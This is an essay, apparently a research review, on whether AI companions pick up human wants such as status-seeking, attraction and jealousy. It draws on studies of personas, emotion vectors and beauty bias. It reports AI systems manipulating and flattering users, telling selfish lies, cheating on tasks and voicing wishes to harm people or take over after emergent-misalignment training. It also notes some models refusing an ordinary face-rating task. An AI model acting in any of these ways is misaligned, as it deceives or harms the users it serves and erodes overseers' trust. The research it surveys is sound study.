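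All this applies only to a system that pursues goals across conversations. The language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had stable preferences but wrote no better when an outcome they preferred depended on the quality of their writing, so a companion built on such a model might never plan for its own reputation.

Boudry doubts that better systems would do so either. He argues that human goals persist in every setting because genes shaped them to, whereas designers can make an AI's goals conditional and temporary. A chess program plays to win, but it won't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate. This is a good reply about being switched off but a weaker one about reputation. A chess program can play perfectly well without representing its plug, but a companion can't do its job without tracking what the user thinks of it. An engineer could tell a companion to ignore its own survival,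 but telling it to ignore whether the user trusts it would make it a worse companion.

### When status stops being useful

Defenders of the original argument can still say that this is not the human motive. A system that wants standing only as a means should lose interest once standing no longer helps. LeCun made a similar point about the coffee robot, which has no more reason to protect itself after it has delivered the coffee, so you can turn it off. People can care about their standing even when it brings them no benefit. A man may brood for a week over a sneer from a stranger he will never meet again, and Byrnes takes this kind of concern as a sign that the human drive is innate.

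Wanting a good reputation for its own sake differs from wanting one because it is useful, and a researcher could test which motive a companion has. The researcher could tell the companion that the user is about to delete his account and that nothing in the conversation will affect anyone afterwards. If the companion still defends its reputation when the user insults it, usefulness can't explain the behaviour. If it stops defending itself, the motive was probably instrumental.

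Keeping someone company, unlike fetching coffee, has no end point. A user's good opinion stays useful as long as he keeps coming back, so the motive to win it may have no reason to lapse while he is a customer. LeCun said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Companions are not superintelligent, but their objective is open-ended by nature, and a safeguard against threats would not stop them from flattering users.

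LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. He asked why else clever but solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. They probably don't because they have little to gain from outranking neighbours they seldom meet, so the instrumental account predicts the same behaviour. An AI companion is in the opposite position, since everything it achieves goes through another person. In the same discussion, LeCun wrote that laws make people adopt the goal of not stealing in order to avoid punishment. If an instrumental goal like that can restrain most of a population, such goals aren't obviously weak.

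An instrumental habit may also persist after it stops being useful. Byrnes gives the example of an AI trying to invent a better solar cell, which may seek out surprises as if it were naturally curious because it has learned that doing so tends to work. A system that learned in the same way that approval nearly always helps might keep seeking it in the rare cases where it doesn't, if its training contained too few of those cases to teach it the exception. Similarly, some people still check their credit score after paying off the mortgage, though nobody has an inborn drive for a credit score. The deleted-account test would help to show whether AI companions form habits of this kind.

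The argument from evolution gives fairly good reason to doubt that a machine would have an inborn eye for beauty, but much weaker reason to doubt that it would want to be looked up to. Status-seeking could still arise in two ways that require neither ancestors nor planning, and either could also produce a taste for beauty. One is imitation of human writing. Boudry himself accepts that a language model can act out human lying and manipulation without having human motives. The other is selection among products, through which companies could breed in traits that nobody designed, much as farmers did with livestock.

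## The argument that training on human data brings them in

The friend who doubted the AI girlfriend thinks she picked up people's snobbery when she learned to talk from them.

1. To predict human writing well, a language model has to represent what people want.
2. A companion is a character that the model builds from those representations.
3. Characters built from human writing have human wants, unless later training removes them.
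4. So a companion will have human wants, including a taste for good looks and a concern for rank, unless later training removes them.

The first premise is the safest, as the story of Linda and David's lukewarm reference illustrates, but it establishes only that the model knows what people want. The other two premises are meant to show that a companion would act on that knowledge. Marks and colleagues made the fullest case for them in February 2026 with the persona selection model.

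### How a language model comes to play someone

The account starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to simulate a huge number of real people, fictional characters and fictional machines. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, for example, it needs some representation of each person in the quarrel.

Developers then format a conversation as a script between a user and an assistant, and have the model write the assistant's lines. This works to some extent even without further training. In one early method, developers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model answered in the same style.

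Post-training settles who the assistant is. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this reply to this message, and they predict that training on the example makes the assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of the idea, the model behaves as if it assigned a probability to each character who might be speaking and updated it by Bayes' rule:

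P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Suppose the model initially treats a kind girlfriend and a snobbish one as equally likely speakers. Developers reward a warm reply when the user says he has lost his job. The kind girlfriend would reply warmly eight times in ten and the snob twice in ten, so the odds move to 4 to 1 in favour of the kind one. A second, similar but independent example moves them to 16 to 1. But if both would laugh at his jokes equally often, even a thousand examples of laughter would not change the odds.

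On this account, training removes a trait only if the examples count against it. Developers are unlikely to write examples about whether a girlfriend mentions her friend's boyfriend's Porsche, so the exception in the third premise is harder to satisfy than it sounds. But kind people in human writing are probably less snobbish than average, so training for kindness should reduce snobbery even where nobody thought to test for it. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but the looser version leads to the same kind of prediction.

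### "Our ancestors", paperclips and old bird names

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it answered that "our ancestors" evolved to seek it out, and also mentioned "our bodies" and "our biology". The model has no ancestors, and Marks and colleagues take the wording as a sign that it builds its assistant partly out of human characters. This is weak evidence by itself, because popular explanations of sugar cravings nearly always say "our ancestors", and a model could repeat the phrase without playing any particular character.

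In a better example, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model apparently represented the assistant as an AI and gave it the kind of secret that AIs have in stories.

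Unexpected effects of training are even stronger evidence. Researchers who trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds found that it also gave the number of US states as 38. The bird names don't imply that number, but an author who used them would probably have lived in the nineteenth century.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Directions in a model's internal activity can control character traits as well as choices between tasks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions form early in pretraining and still control the same traits after post-training. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), models that have only been through pretraining encode emotion as well as the finished versions do. Marks and colleagues caution that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which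 would lead researchers to find too many inherited ones.

Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised and said that it does. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing. They may well be right, but a theory that can explain any unlifelike behaviour as a failed attempt to play a character is hard to refute. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a more testable version. If post-training only selects and refines a character, researchers should be able to understand much of the finished model's behaviour by examining the model as it was before post-training.

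Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the theory explains. At one extreme, the underlying model might have alien goals of its own and use the assistant as a mask. At the other, it might be like an operating system that runs characters but has no goals itself. They lean towards the view that characters explain a good deal, because reusing a character is a simpler way for training to succeed than building a new source of goals. But chess programs have learned to pursue victory without human games to copy, so a model with much heavier post-training might acquire goals that no character in its training text had.

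The characters a model learns from human writing include machines, which complicates the third premise. A model learns early in post-training that the assistant is an AI, so it draws on fictional AIs as well as on people. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. People also often write that computers don't care what anyone looks like or earns. A companion that presents itself as an AI might show no interest in a man's salary because AIs in books don't, and the first friend would then be right for the wrong reason. A companion described as having a human name, an age and a job in marketing has mostly human examples to follow.

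### What researchers found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

The sceptical friend needs evidence that something learned from human writing affects what a model chooses, as well as what it can describe. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues provided some evidence of this for emotions. They took 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 very short stories for each, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion.

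They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, skipping the first 49 tokens of each so that the emotion had time to become apparent. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over all its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors reflected more than particular words, they gave the model messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

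The preference test used 64 activities, ranging from helpful and sociable to unsafe. The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, 4,032 comparisons in all, and used the results to give each activity an Elo score, as chess players are rated from their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The more the model preferred an activity, the more that activity tended to activate the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and the less it tended to activate the "hostile" one (−0.74).

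A correlation could mean only that the model recognises pleasant activities as pleasant, so Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the model's processing of only half the activities and reran the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the affected activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity evenly matched with a rival would then win about 77 per cent of the time in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its earlier correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

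A representation of bliss can change what the model picks, and Sofroniew and colleagues think it comes largely from human writing. They call this a functional emotion. It is not yet a functional motive, because the model only had to choose between options and never had to work for one. The vectors track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whoever has it, and don't seem to record a lasting mood. If a companion still acted hurt on Thursday about a party on Tuesday, it would probably be inferring the hurt again from the saved conversation.

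Romantic attraction falls somewhere between an emotion like love and a bodily state like hunger, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect emotions and bodily states to differ in practice. They presume that models also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort, since human writing is full of them. But assistants often express enthusiasm or concern and rarely express bodily states outside role-play. They mention one exception, a Claude model that claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This pattern is more reassuring for someone using a chatbot for tax advice than for the user of a companion app, where the chatbot is in role nearly all the time.

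The astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris doubts that the vectors represent emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), she argues that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left and a deadline, and that the vectors pick these up because people describe such situations in emotional language. She points out that adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more on tasks although its writing showed no desperation. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that preference for a task correlated with the emotional intensity the vectors picked up on it (0.35 to 0.43 across models), but only inconsistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that several models other than Claude also arrange emotions by pleasantness and intensity, which fits either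 interpretation.

The disagreement matters in practice for a jealous companion. If jealousy works like an emotion in the model, calming it should make the companion less controlling. If Peiris is right, the model may be recognising a familiar scene, with one partner at home and the other out with a good-looking colleague, and writing what usually comes next. Calming it might then soften the companion's tone without stopping it from trying to keep the user at home.

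### What human writing leaves out

A man on a first date reacts to a face before he can put the reaction into words. If he writes about the evening, he writes that there was a spark. A model trained on his account can learn that people report sparks and text the next morning, but it does not acquire his reaction to the face. In Byrnes's terms, the model has the record left by the brain's reward circuits but lacks the circuits themselves.

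This doesn't rule out a taste for beauty. Characters in books pursue people the narrator calls gorgeous, so a model playing such a character may do the same. But the model would be responding to the description, and the taste could disappear if the same person were described plainly. Models that also train on captioned photographs get a little closer to responding to the face itself, though a caption is still someone's description of it.

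Status behaviour differs from attraction in that people do much of it in words. They boast, drop names, apologise to the boss and laugh at his jokes, and a transcript contains the boast or the apology itself. Learning to predict office emails therefore trains a model to defer, while learning to predict love poems trains it only in how people talk about attraction. Imitation should therefore reproduce status behaviour more faithfully than attraction. Planning likewise gives a machine more reason to seek a good reputation than to seek physical beauty.

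Writing is also an unrepresentative record of how couples behave. Few people post on a forum to say they weren't jealous when their girlfriend went to a party, and novelists usually make trouble for a contented couple. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists jealousy in forums and dramatic fiction among the possible causes of possessive companions, along with tuning for engagement and users who choose controlling characters. The paper presumes that such text is plentiful in training data but doesn't measure it. A model's typical lover is probably more jealous than the average human one, at least when the conversation reads like a novel. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman describes a companion based on a character from a book she didn't know, who seemed a gentleman at first and later told her what not to wear.

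A companion that plays such a character convincingly may not have absorbed his traits very deeply. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this for beliefs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Then they had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin and used the probe on claims the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether.

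They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character moved the old beliefs only 0.05 towards "true", and the model maintained such claims 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough method trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on descriptions of itself as that character. This moved the beliefs by 0.12, and the model maintained them 62 per cent of the time. A system prompt alone made the model talk like Darwin but hardly changed its internal representation of what is true.

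Wants may not behave like beliefs, but if they do, a jealous girlfriend character who exists only in a system prompt is mostly a performance, while one that a company has trained into the model could be harder to change. The third premise probably shouldn't be applied to all characters alike.

### What the ratings add

Post-training can also choose a character without the unwanted trait. A developer can reward replies like "Have a great time, tell me about it tomorrow" whenever a user mentions a party. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes pretraining as setting the persona and post-training as strengthening or weakening it. Most of the weakening happens in preference optimisation, the stage that uses raters' comparisons of replies.

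These ratings are a second source of human preferences. They reflect what the person receiving the reply wants, while text reflects what the people in it want. A model that learns to continue a snob's diary learns to write as someone who wants a rich husband. A rater who likes to feel admired will favour admiring replies, which teaches the model to flatter people rather than to seek admiration.

Pretraining text and human ratings could influence the unemployed man's companion in opposite ways. The text includes girlfriends who go cold, while raters would favour a companion that tells him his employer was a fool. Knox and colleagues note that even preference data from carefully selected professional raters encourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. Ratings could therefore remove much of the snobbery that worries the sceptical friend and leave the man with a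 companion that approves of him whatever he does. That approval would also come from human influence, though not the kind the friend predicted.

Ratings can correct only the behavior that raters see. If raters never compare how a companion talks about a surgeon with how it talks about a cleaner, it may keep the habits it learned from the original text. Raters may even strengthen these habits by preferring replies that sound more respectful to the surgeon.

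Post-training nevertheless makes a visible difference. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, gave four models 368 prompts like those people send to companions. Every model encouraged the bond much more often than it set limits, but the models differed markedly, although all of them had presumably learned from broadly similar human writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put a well-behaved character into the training text from the start. By the end of pretraining, the resulting model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3, a difference that could be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, so the text alone had not determined how the character would behave.

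A model can also drift from the character its developer selected. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used simulated conversations to measure how far models move from their usual assistant persona. The models stayed close to it when discussing coding or writing and drifted furthest in philosophical and therapy-like conversations. Companion apps consist largely of emotional conversation, so testing a model on spreadsheet work is a poor check of how it will behave as a companion.

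### What a manipulative lover might teach

Suppose a company wants its companion to be exciting and trains it on thousands of lines from manipulative lovers, who sulk, test their partners' loyalty and threaten to hurt themselves if left alone. The persona selection model predicts that the companion would behave badly outside romance as well, because of an effect called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained a model to write computer code with hidden security holes. The model also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that malicious people are more likely than competent and honest ones to slip security holes into a stranger's program without telling him, so the training makes the model more likely to act as a malicious assistant in general. When the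 user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the broad effect goes away, since writing what someone asked for isn't a sign of malice.

By the same reasoning, a companion trained on dialogue from manipulative lovers should also become less honest when it discusses money or works as a tutor. A person who threatens self-harm to keep a partner from going to a party is probably more willing than most to lie about other things. But if every training example opened with a user asking for a scene with a manipulative lover, the damage should mostly stay within such scenes. How the company framed the examples would then matter as much as which dialogue it chose.

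No published experiment seems to have trained a model on lovers' dialogue and checked whether it picked up attraction or status-seeking. The closest is *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which covers three personality traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and a sensitive ego) and psychopathy (callousness). The researchers trained seven GPT, Gemini and Llama models to answer standard questionnaires for these traits as a person with extreme scores would. Training the Machiavellian version took only 36 questions.

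The models then took a questionnaire that shared no items with the earlier one. Models trained to be Machiavellian averaged 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, against 2.73 for the originals. They also approved of harmful acts in 54 per cent of dilemmas where the harm served no greater good, up from 22 per cent. Models trained on narcissism told an average of 1.62 selfish lies in three opportunities, up from 1.03 before training. Training on the opposite answers lowered the combined score for the three traits from 2.73 to 1.89, so the same method can also produce a milder character.

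This supports the prediction that a small amount of training on a manipulative character spreads to other situations. But questionnaire items describe a personality outright, unlike a lover's text message, and the researchers tested the models with questions answered by a number or a choice between two actions, not in conversation. Every dark version also scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had aimed for, so training a companion to be vain might also make it scheming.

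In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that human writing would have the same effect. They identified internal features that cause emergent misalignment in four open models, and most of these concerned the pursuit of power and control. Strengthening one of them made a model output "One world, one people, all worshipping me". The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features and found villains, coercive relationships and stories of domination. So far, these findings are what the sceptical friend would expect.

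But training on those pages did not reliably make the models misbehave. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When the researchers had another model turn the same material into questions and answers, the rate rose to 10.4 per cent, with fewer than a tenth of the answers incoherent. Training the same model on questions and answers based on random web pages gave a rate of 4.0 per cent, so the villainous content contributed. Vetter and colleagues can't yet tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing raised the rate. They suggest that training on the questions and answers may attach a character the model already knows to the assistant role, which the original web pages do badly.

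A company that trained its companion on old novels full of cruel lovers might therefore not make it cruel, though perhaps only because the companion would start writing like a novel. A company that had a language model produce ten thousand chats between users and a cruel lover would be using the format that made models take on a character's traits in these experiments. Companions talk in chats, so the second method is the more natural way to train one. The evidence comes from fairly small open models and a short list of test questions. Vetter and colleagues also added their pages after pretraining, so their result doesn't show that villains in the original training text are harmless.

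Emergent misalignment also may not amount to adopting a single bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. In a companion app with many characters, manipulative behavior might then appear even in a character written as a kindly grandmother. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model separately on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as bad. Others behaved badly but still identified themselves as well-behaved AI systems, which a model playing a single bad character would do only if that character were lying.

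The damage seems easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small amount of harmless data reversed it, even when the data had nothing to do with good behaviour. But a company has to notice the problem first, and Weckauff and colleagues' results suggest that asking the companion what sort of girlfriend it is won't reveal it. The company would have to test how the companion behaves, including on subjects unrelated to romance.

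## Attraction: whether models favour the beautiful, the rich and the similar

Suppose the unemployed man sends his AI girlfriend a selfie. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues such as intelligence and honesty, a bias called the attractiveness halo effect. Attractive defendants tend to get lighter sentences, and attractive employees higher pay. If the companion's model has the same bias, it may treat his account of why he lost his job as less believable than the same account from a better-looking man.

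### The same face with and without a beauty filter

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) looked for the halo effect in seven open models that read images as well as text. They used photographs of 462 people, all in identical clothes with neutral expressions, and a copy of each photograph retouched with a popular selfie app's beauty filter. Human raters found 96.1 per cent of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive. Because the study compared two versions of the same person, differences between people couldn't explain a change in a model's answers.

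A model saw one face at a time and had to choose between two words. It might have to say whether the person was confident or insecure, with no neutral answer allowed. The order of the options can affect a model's choice, so the researchers put each question in four different orders and repeated each version three times. A face's score is the share of those twelve answers that gave the positive word:

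score = positive answers / 12

If a model calls a woman confident six times without the filter and nine times with it, her score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The researchers used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the filtered and unfiltered scores together and estimates the probability of a gap this large if the filter made no difference. They counted an effect only if that probability was below 1 in 100.

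The researchers asked 91 questions about jobs, traits and circumstances such as wealth. To test for a halo effect, they used the 33 questions that contrasted a good trait with a bad one.

| Model | Share of all 91 questions where the filter changed the answers | Traits with a halo effect, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 89.0% | 31 |
| Phi 3.5 | 79.1% | 28 |
| DeepSeek | 90.1% | 28 |
| Molmo | 80.2% | 30 |
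| Qwen2 | 81.3% | 28 |
| Pixtral | 86.8% | 33 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 80.2% | 32 |

Chance alone would produce a false alarm on about one question in a hundred, far fewer than these results show. The filter mattered about as often for traits that a face can't reveal as for pairs of jobs in which looks might help, such as model and make-up artist. In all seven models, it affected judgements of women more than judgements of men, as it does when people judge.

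It is hard to tell from these counts how large the effect is, however. With 462 faces on each side, the test can detect quite a small shift, so a halo on all 33 traits could mean that Pixtral favours attractive people only slightly on each one. Gulati and colleagues also chose many of the traits because they expected looks to influence them, so the same models might show fewer halo effects on randomly chosen traits. And beauty filters make people look younger, so some of the effect may be a response to youth.

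Even with these reservations, this is good evidence that human attraction carries over as a bias, because faces influenced the models' judgements about things unrelated to appearance. The experiment gave the models no chance to seek anyone's company, so it can't show whether attraction also carries over as a motive.

### Commercial models overrate faces but rank them much as people do

Gulati and colleagues tested only fairly small models that they could run themselves, because the licences for their photographs barred them from sending the images to commercial models. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) compared four widely used commercial models with 2,513 people, using a different set of 102 faces. They also report that a psychologist, Kramer, found a halo effect in ChatGPT in 2025, so the effect probably isn't confined to small models.

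Each model rated one face per request, from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). A model can give different answers to the same request, so the researchers averaged several ratings of each face. Six ratings were enough for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.3, but Grok 4.20 needed 41 because its ratings were less consistent.

| Rater | Average rating | Rank correlation with the average human ratings |
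|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | 0.59 (a typical person against everyone else) |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.58 |

The models gave much higher ratings than people did but ranked the faces in largely the same order. If people give two faces a 2 and a 4, a model might give them a 4 and a 5. Every model except Grok matched the average human ranking better than a typical person did. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because averaging removes random variation from their scores, while each person rated each face only once.

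Grandas and colleagues offer several explanations for the high ratings, all of which they call speculative. Models may have learned during post-training that people like generous answers. Safety training may also discourage low scores. In pilot tests, some models refused to rate faces at all on the grounds that it was harmful, and the researchers had to add a system prompt telling them to reply only with a number. But no model except Grok ever gave a seven, which safety training against unkind answers would not explain. The models may avoid both ends of the scale.

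Another possibility is that the models rate faces against a different average. People probably compare a photograph with the faces they see around them. The models learned from a huge range of internet pictures, many of them badly lit or taken from an odd angle, so a sharp, well-lit portrait may score well by comparison. A researcher could test this by giving the same portraits to versions of a model from before and after post-training. The training pictures are the likelier cause if both versions overrate the portraits, and post-training is likelier if only the later version does.

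With other characteristics held constant, people rated men's faces 0.65 points below women's, while the gap in the models' ratings was only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. People's ratings fell by about 0.04 points for each year of a face's age, so a man of forty would score about half a point lower than a man of twenty-eight. The models' ratings fell at much the same rate, though Grok's fell slightly more slowly. Grandas and colleagues suggest that post-training may have suppressed differences by sex and ethnicity, which developers regard as sensitive, but not differences by age.

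Qoves, the company that ran this experiment, sells personalised beauty advice, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But the researchers published their plan in advance, and the company has no obvious interest in reporting that popular chatbots overrate looks.

The close agreement on ranking is evidence that the models have learned which faces people find beautiful. Models trained on captioned photographs can reproduce the human ranking without responding to a face as a person would. The generous scores don't suggest attraction either. A person strongly drawn to beauty would presumably rate the beautiful faces far above the plain ones, but the models' scores were closer together. The man's AI girlfriend might well tell him that he is better-looking than average, but she would probably tell most other men the same.

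### Peter and Kate choose between looks and income

Raters give up nothing when they rate someone, and people who say that looks hardly matter may still pursue the best-looking person in the room. Economists therefore distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose. Gu and colleagues tried to apply this distinction to language models.

The researchers first asked GPT-4.1 whether people prioritise physical attractiveness over financial success when choosing partners, and it answered yes. In the role of Peter, an attractive man earning $80,000 a year, it then chose between an attractive woman earning $70,000 and an average-looking woman earning $90,000. It picked the more attractive woman, which was consistent with its answer. But when the researchers told it that it was Kate, with the same looks and salary as Peter, and offered it two men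 who matched the two women, it picked the richer man.

Gu and colleagues measured how far such choices depart from a model's general answers. They put each general question in eleven wordings and compared the share of answers that favoured a principle with the share of choices in specific scenarios that followed it:

deviation = |share in scenarios − share in general answers|

In the researchers' worked example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 general answers (0.82) but follows it in only 5 of 10 scenarios (0.50), a deviation of 0.32. Across 23 topics, most of them unrelated to dating, the average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took no side on most of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

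In the dating example, though, GPT-4.1 was asked what people prioritise and what one invented woman, Kate, would do, so the "stated preference" is not really the model's own. The two answers would be consistent if most people put looks first and Kate is an exception. It would be fairer to ask the model what it would look for in a partner, or what women in Kate's position usually choose.

The switch also exaggerates the difference between men and women. A model that must give one answer will tend to give the likelier one, so if it predicted that 52 women in 100 would choose the richer man, it might choose him for Kate every time. It may also be wrong about which man most women would choose. In Walter and colleagues' 45-country survey, women rated looks very slightly above financial prospects. GPT-4.1 may have been following the stereotype that women marry for money rather than what women say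 they want.

When asked to justify Kate's choice, GPT-4.1 answered that an attractive and financially stable woman might value compatibility and long-term stability, and that the difference in looks was not extreme. Yet it chose the better-looking candidate for Peter, who had the same looks and income as Kate and faced the same difference. Only the sex of the people in the question had changed, and the explanation didn't mention it. A companion that gave a richer user more attention might likewise explain that the two of them have more in common.

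This is evidence of role-play and of some knowledge of how people expect men and women to choose. It counts slightly against a functional motive, because a taste for beauty that persisted across roles should have led GPT-4.1 to favour the more attractive man when it played Kate, too. But these are single illustrative answers, and such a taste could be too weak to overcome a stereotype.

An operator can also turn role-played tastes into pursuit without the model having any motive. Fan and colleagues connected their simulated marriage market to a program that decides which candidate each character proposes to. The language model scores the candidates, and the program considers only those who score higher than the character's current partner or minimum standard. For each of them it calculates:

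priority = gain in score × estimated chance of acceptance

Suppose one woman would improve a male character's score by 0.4 but has a 20 per cent chance of accepting him, while another would improve it by 0.2 and has a 60 per cent chance. Multiplying each improvement by the chance of acceptance gives priorities of 0.08 and 0.12, so he proposes to the second woman. The program revises its estimates after each answer, so characters can learn who is unlikely to accept them. He looks like a man who wants a beautiful wife and settles for a realistic match, but his taste comes from instructions in the prompt and his persistence from a few lines of ordinary code. A dating service could build the same system around a model with no inclination to pursue anyone, and its customers would still experience snobbery.

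### Likeable people on paper

AI companions communicate mostly in words, so a user's personality may affect them more than his face. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* is about social attraction, meaning whether someone seems likeable and would make a good friend. Communication researchers distinguish this from physical attraction and from task attraction, the wish to work with someone.

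The researchers wrote profiles of invented people who differed in traits such as warmth, fairness in giving and taking, and behaviour in an argument. They designed some to be attractive, some mixed and some unattractive. In the first study, 34 models rated twelve profiles of students on a seven-point scale. The attractive profiles averaged 6.16, the mixed ones 4.70 and the unattractive ones 2.93, and every model put the three groups in that order.

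Fourteen models then rated six shorter profiles of employees at a start-up, and in the third study 198 people rated the same six. Half the people saw versions in which the researchers had swapped the sex of each character by changing the name and pronouns. The averages for those versions were:

| Profiles | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 |

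People and models ranked the profiles in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between their average ratings. But the models rated the attractive characters higher than people did and the unattractive ones lower. Grandas and colleagues found the reverse for faces, which the models scored within a narrow range. Models may have learned to avoid harsh judgements of people's looks but not of their personalities.

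Swapping the characters' sex barely changed the models' average rating, which was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones. But sex did determine GPT-4.1's choices for Peter and Kate. The two results are compatible, because a model can rate Dominic and Dominique as equally likeable and still predict that men and women want different things from a partner.

The near-perfect correlation rests on only six characters, which the researchers designed to be easy to tell apart. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the first drafts of the original student profiles, so the descriptions may suit the way such models read. The largest disagreement was over Theo, a man who showed little warmth and wasn't reliably available. People liked him better than the models did. Friends usually make allowances when someone who has just lost his job becomes withdrawn and slow to reply.

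Like the ratings of faces, these ratings are evidence of knowledge, but they offer little evidence of bias, since warmth and fairness are sensible things to look for in a friend. They don't show that a model would rather talk to Dominic than to Theo. The paper calls for research on behaviour, such as whom raters choose as a partner and whether they continue a conversation.

### Whether agents choose partners like themselves

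People tend to choose friends and spouses who resemble them, a preference that sociologists call homophily. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task and had it choose one of six other agents to work with. The candidates differed only in a two-sentence personality description, and the prompt stated that they were identical in ability, speed and cost.

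Five of the candidates each had a high level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The sixth was average in all of them. In 150 trials where the choosing agent had no personality of its own, it picked the conscientious candidate 68.7 per cent of the time, the open one 22.0 per cent and the neurotic one 9.3 per cent. It picked the open candidate for every creative task, and the neurotic one was picked most often for tasks that involved finding flaws.

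The researchers then gave the choosing agent one of the five marked personalities and ran another 225 trials, each including a candidate with the same personality. The agents chose that candidate 25 times, or in 11.1 per cent of trials, compared with the 16.7 per cent expected from random choice.

The agents had strong favourites before they had personalities, so those earlier preferences are a better comparison than random choice. They imply a match in 20 per cent of trials, or 45 in all, if personality made no difference. Most of the shortfall comes from the conscientious agents.

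| Personality of the choosing agent | Matches expected from the earlier trials, out of 45 | Matches observed, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 31 | 13 |
| Open | 10 | 11 |
| Neurotic | 4 | 1 |
| Extraverted | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 0 | 0 |

Conscientious agents often explained that they already had planning covered and needed someone with ideas or an eye for errors. The other agents chose roughly as they would have without a personality. Wang and colleagues also report that the agents chose partners whose personalities differed from their own more than chance would predict. This adds little, because any two different marked personalities in the experiment are equally far apart, so the measure mostly counts the same 25 matches again.

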